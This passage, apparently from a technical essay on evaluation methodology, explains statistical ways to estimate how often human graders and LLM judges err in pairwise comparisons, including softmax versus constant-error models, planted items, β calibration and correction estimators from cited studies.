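Suppose four people grade 400 items and split three to one on 33% of them. The constant-error model predicts 39%, which is about two and a half standard errors too high, so that model is probably wrong. The normal model passes this test. A researcher could adjust the gaps in another model until it also gave 33%, but the three-to-one splits would then no longer test that model. A new test of this kind would need six graders.

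The normal model could pass and still give the wrong error rate. If 10% of the items mislead every grader and have the same mix of gaps as the rest, the splits in the table would stay the same, but the true error rate in the second row would be 26% instead of 20%.

### Agreement as the quality gap grows

Agreement rises with the quality gap under the softmax model but is the same at every gap under the constant-error model. Testing which model fits better requires a measure of the gap that is independent of the graders' verdicts. Otherwise the test is circular, because pairs on which graders happen to agree will get large estimated gaps.

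Fan and colleagues' ReFigBench has such a measure. A language model, GPT-5.4, scored each reconstructed slide out of 100, and people separately compared pairs of slides made from the same figure. The person picked a winner in 2,990 of these comparisons, and the table shows how often the winner also had the higher score.

| Difference between the two scores | Match, one scoring run | Match, average of three runs |
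|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

If the people and the language model each had a constant error rate, every row would show about the same match rate. The softmax formula fits much better. If we use the averaged scores and treat the middle of each range as typical, the log-odds of a match are 0.12 to 0.15 per point in each of the first three rows.

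The match is better with averaged scores because a single score varies by about three points from run to run. That noise makes some close pairs look clear, which flattens the curve. Treating single-run scores as the true quality would give too low a β and overestimate people's errors on clear pairs.

The same data give an upper limit on how often graders depart from the majority view. As with the research reports, no judge can match individual graders more often than the majority view does. GPT-5.4 matched 72% of the verdicts overall, or 75% with averaged scores, so graders went against the majority at most 25–28% of the time. But two people agreed only 59% of the time, which implies that graders went against the majority at least 29% of the time if their errors are independent and the 59% excludes ties. The conflict is small, and the 59% may include ties, which would understate how consistent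 people are when they pick a winner.

A match rate that rises with the difference in score doesn't show that either the judge or the graders are right. One slide in ReFigBench looked almost exactly like the source figure, but nearly all its arrows pointed backwards, and GPT-5.4 marked it down heavily for this. If a judge and most graders both overlooked such errors, they would still match more often on pairs with a large difference in score.

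### Cycles

A grader who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has made at least one mistake if the three outputs have a true order. With a constant error rate and independent errors, the chance of a cycle is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is half the rate at which two graders disagree. At 73% agreement, the model therefore predicts cycles in 13.5% of triples. Someone flipping a coin would produce them in 25%.

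The softmax model predicts fewer cycles than a constant-error model with the same average agreement on the three pairs, because the gap between the best and worst outputs is the sum of the other two gaps and graders seldom misjudge it. If βd is 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C, the softmax model predicts a cycle 12.7% of the time and the constant-error model predicts one 16.6% of the time.

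This check should use one grader's comparisons at a time. Suppose three graders rank outputs A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. None of them produces a cycle, but if each comparison goes to one of the three at random, a third of the triples will be cycles, compared with a quarter from coin flips.

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) uses a related idea to estimate the error rates of six language models without an answer key. Each model compares every pair of texts twice, with the order swapped. Each text's score is its wins minus its losses. Four texts in a consistent ranking score 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the first text beats the other three, and those three beat one another in a cycle, the scores are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Li estimates the error rate as the one that would make the scores depart from those of a consistent ranking by the amount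 observed. A model that always preferred the longer text would rank the texts consistently, so the method would estimate its error rate as zero.

### Planting items with known answers

A project can mix in items with known answers and count the graders' mistakes on them. This works best for facts such as doses and calculations, because there is no answer key for tone.

To measure an error rate near 0.16 to within 0.03, with 95% confidence, a project needs

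1.96² × 0.16 × 0.84 / 0.03² ≈ 574

verdicts. About 144 would give a margin of six points instead of three. A single grader who sees 50 planted items gets an estimate that could be ten points too high or too low.

The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. If five people each grade the same 115 items, they produce 575 verdicts. But if their errors on the same item have a correlation of 0.2, those verdicts give only as precise an estimate as about 320 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to four percentage points.

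Planted items also mislead if they are easier than the real ones. This can easily happen because items with undisputed answers are often the obvious ones. In the three-level softmax example, graders err on 23.1% of pairs overall but on only 4.7% of the easiest third. A project that planted only pairs like those would estimate the error rate at about one-fifth of its true value.

Graders may also recognise planted items, perhaps because the items look artificial or are repeated. If graders with a 16% error rate spot half the planted items and take enough care to get all of those right, the measured rate will be 8%.

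Verifying a random sample of real items after the graders have finished avoids both problems. Resnick and colleagues list fields where the true answer often becomes known later, such as forecasting, once the event has happened, and fraud detection, after an investigation. The sample has to be random. If only the scans that a radiologist flags lead to a biopsy, the biopsies won't reveal the tumours that the radiologist missed.

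### Calibrating β on tasks with known rewards

A developer who knows how much better one output is than another, and not just which is better, can estimate β directly. Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of calibration in simulations and a small user study. The task was to move across a grid of coloured squares, where a reward function sets the value of each colour. They first gave a person the reward function and asked for feedback based on it. They then chose the β that made this feedback most probable and used it to infer an unknown reward function from new feedback. They cite similar earlier work with a driving simulator.

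People could give feedback by demonstrating a route, choosing the better of two routes, or stopping a route partway. In the simulations, the researchers calibrated β on four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each. They then inferred a new reward function from another five pieces and measured how much reward an agent would lose by following it instead of the true one. When the simulated person was noisy, the calibrated β did much better than the usual default of 1 and about as well as the true β.

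Assuming too high a β did the most damage because a single mistake can then almost rule out the true reward function. Suppose someone chooses a route that is worse by 1. Under the true reward function, the softmax formula gives this choice a probability of 27% if β is 1, but only 0.7% if β is 5. Assuming too low a β is less harmful. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever the assumed β.

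Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. That is sensible for learning rewards but not for estimating error rates, because a β that is too low overstates how often graders err.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Calibrating β helped when people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moments, although knowing the exact bias often helped much more. Calibration didn't help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, and the best β then varied a lot from one reward function to another. A grader's β on planted pairs could likewise differ from their β on real ones.

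The user study had seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard to give. Calibration improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations, and it helped especially when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. With comparisons alone, calibration did no worse than the default, since people made few mistakes. Graders mostly make comparisons, so the study offers little evidence that calibration would help with grading. It also didn't test whether the fitted β gave the right error rate.

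To try this in grading, a developer could take pairs of answers that are identical except that one contains extra factual errors. If graders pick the worse answer 27% of the time when it has one extra error, β is 1 per error, and the softmax model predicts that they will pick it 12% of the time when it has two. If they pick it 25% of the time instead, either the number of errors is a poor measure of the gap that graders perceive, or the model is wrong.

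### How far estimates fall short of verified error

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) checked estimates of LLM judges' error against human labels. Seven models each judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, ten times under each of three prompts. At least two people had already labelled every answer, with a third settling disagreements. Zhang and Martinez estimated the judges' error with a latent-class model that ignored these labels and assumed that the ten verdicts on each answer were independent, given the correct verdict.

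The estimate was too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The median shortfall was 0.31 in the sum of two error rates: the share of bad answers accepted and the share of good answers rejected. If half the answers are good, a shortfall of that size makes the estimated share of all answers graded wrongly about 15 percentage points too low. The model's 95% intervals for the share of bad answers accepted never contained the verified value.

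The assumption of independence fails because an LLM judge that gets an item wrong once tends to get it wrong again. On the dataset with equal numbers of good and bad answers, ten verdicts gave only as much information as one or two independent ones. Most items got nearly unanimous verdicts, which implies high accuracy under a model that assumes independence. More verdicts don't solve this. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total of 0.25, the estimate was too low by 0.225 with three verdicts per item and by 0.216 with twenty.

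Zhang and Martinez then fitted a model that also estimates the correlation, which generally requires at least five verdicts per item. This model still underestimated the total in 26 of the 42 cases. On the balanced dataset, 19 of its 21 intervals contained the verified share of bad answers that were accepted, but the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average.

These results don't show how large the shortfall would be for human graders. Ten verdicts from one language model are more like one person grading an item ten times than ten people grading it once. Different people probably share fewer mistakes, so the shortfall is likely to be smaller. But when graders share mistakes, the estimated error rate should still be too low.

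### Combining a few verified answers with many grades

A project might have thousands of grades but be able to verify only a few hundred. Suppose two people grade every item and agree 73% of the time. If each item has one correct grade, their disagreements contribute 13.5 percentage points to their average error rate, as before, so the project can verify only a random sample of the items where they agree. If the grade they agree on is wrong for 20 of 200 such items, their average error rate is 0.135 + 0.73 × 0.10, or about 21%, with a margin of three points.

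This is a form of stratified sampling, which divides items into groups, samples each group at random and weights each group's result by its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, study it as a way to audit language models. They group a model's answers by the model's stated confidence. That confidence can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, because the sampling within each group is random.

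They tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, using the answer key in place of human auditors. With 200 verified answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, and by 4.6 points when the samples were about equal in size. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helped only a little with proportional samples and made the estimate worse with roughly equal ones.

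In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend the theory to human graders who make mistakes. Let s be the share of good outputs that graders pass and u the share of bad ones they pass. If graders pass a share r of all outputs, the share that deserves a pass is

θ = (r − u) / (s − u).

Suppose graders pass 70% of 10,000 outputs. Someone then verifies a random sample of 300 and finds that 200 are good and 100 are bad. Graders had passed 180 of the good outputs and 30 of the bad ones, so the pass rate is s = 0.9 for good outputs and u = 0.3 for bad ones. The estimated share of all 10,000 outputs that are good is then θ = (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 67%.

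The margin of error on this 67% is about seven points, and even millions more unverified grades would hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty is in s and u. Checking directly, by taking the share of good outputs among the 300, also gives 67%, with a margin of 5.3 points. The correction is more precise than direct checking only if graders separate good outputs from bad ones well. With s at 0.95 and u at 0.1, it would need less than half as many verified answers for the same precision, provided there were plenty of unverified grades.

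Choi and colleagues found that LLM judges rarely met this condition. On one benchmark, only six of 56 pairings of a judge with a model would have reduced the number of human labels needed, and on the other benchmark no pairing would have.

A similar correction works for pairwise comparison if graders err equally often whichever model wrote the better answer. A model that truly wins 70% of its comparisons appears to win 63.6% if graders err 16% of the time. Subtracting 0.16 from 0.636 and dividing by 0.68 recovers the 70%. If graders favour one model's style, the correction needs two error rates, one for comparisons where that model wrote the better answer and one for comparisons where the other did.

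Knowing s and u also helps in checking an LLM judge. Even a judge that never errs, if tested against the graders in the 10,000-output example, will appear to reject 14% of the good outputs and accept 22% of the bad ones, because the graders mislabelled some of each. Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's true rates, provided that the judge's errors are independent of the graders' among outputs with the same right answer. None of these corrections shows which individual verdicts were wrong.

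The correction also assumes that s, the share of good outputs that graders mark as good, and u, the share of bad outputs that they mark as good, are the same for the verified items and the rest. Suppose easy planted items suggest that s is 0.95 and u is 0.05, but on real items they are 0.85 and 0.25. The correction then gives 42% for a weak model with 30% good outputs and 76% for a strong model with 80% good outputs. The estimated gap between the models is about a third smaller than the true gap of 50 points.

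*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) demonstrates the problem with simulated judge errors on four AI agents. Applying one pair of error rates to all four gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. The paper recommends verifying a random sample of each agent's work. Its estimator predicts every outcome from the judge's verdict and other information, then uses the sample to correct the average prediction. This kept the bias below 0.3 points, and the estimator remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

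The simplest version for human graders uses the grade itself as the prediction. In the example with 10,000 outputs, graders passed 210 of the 300 verified outputs, but only 200 deserved to pass. Their pass rate on the sample was 3.3 points too high, and subtracting this from 70% gives 67% again. The margin is 4.7 points, smaller than for either of the other two methods.
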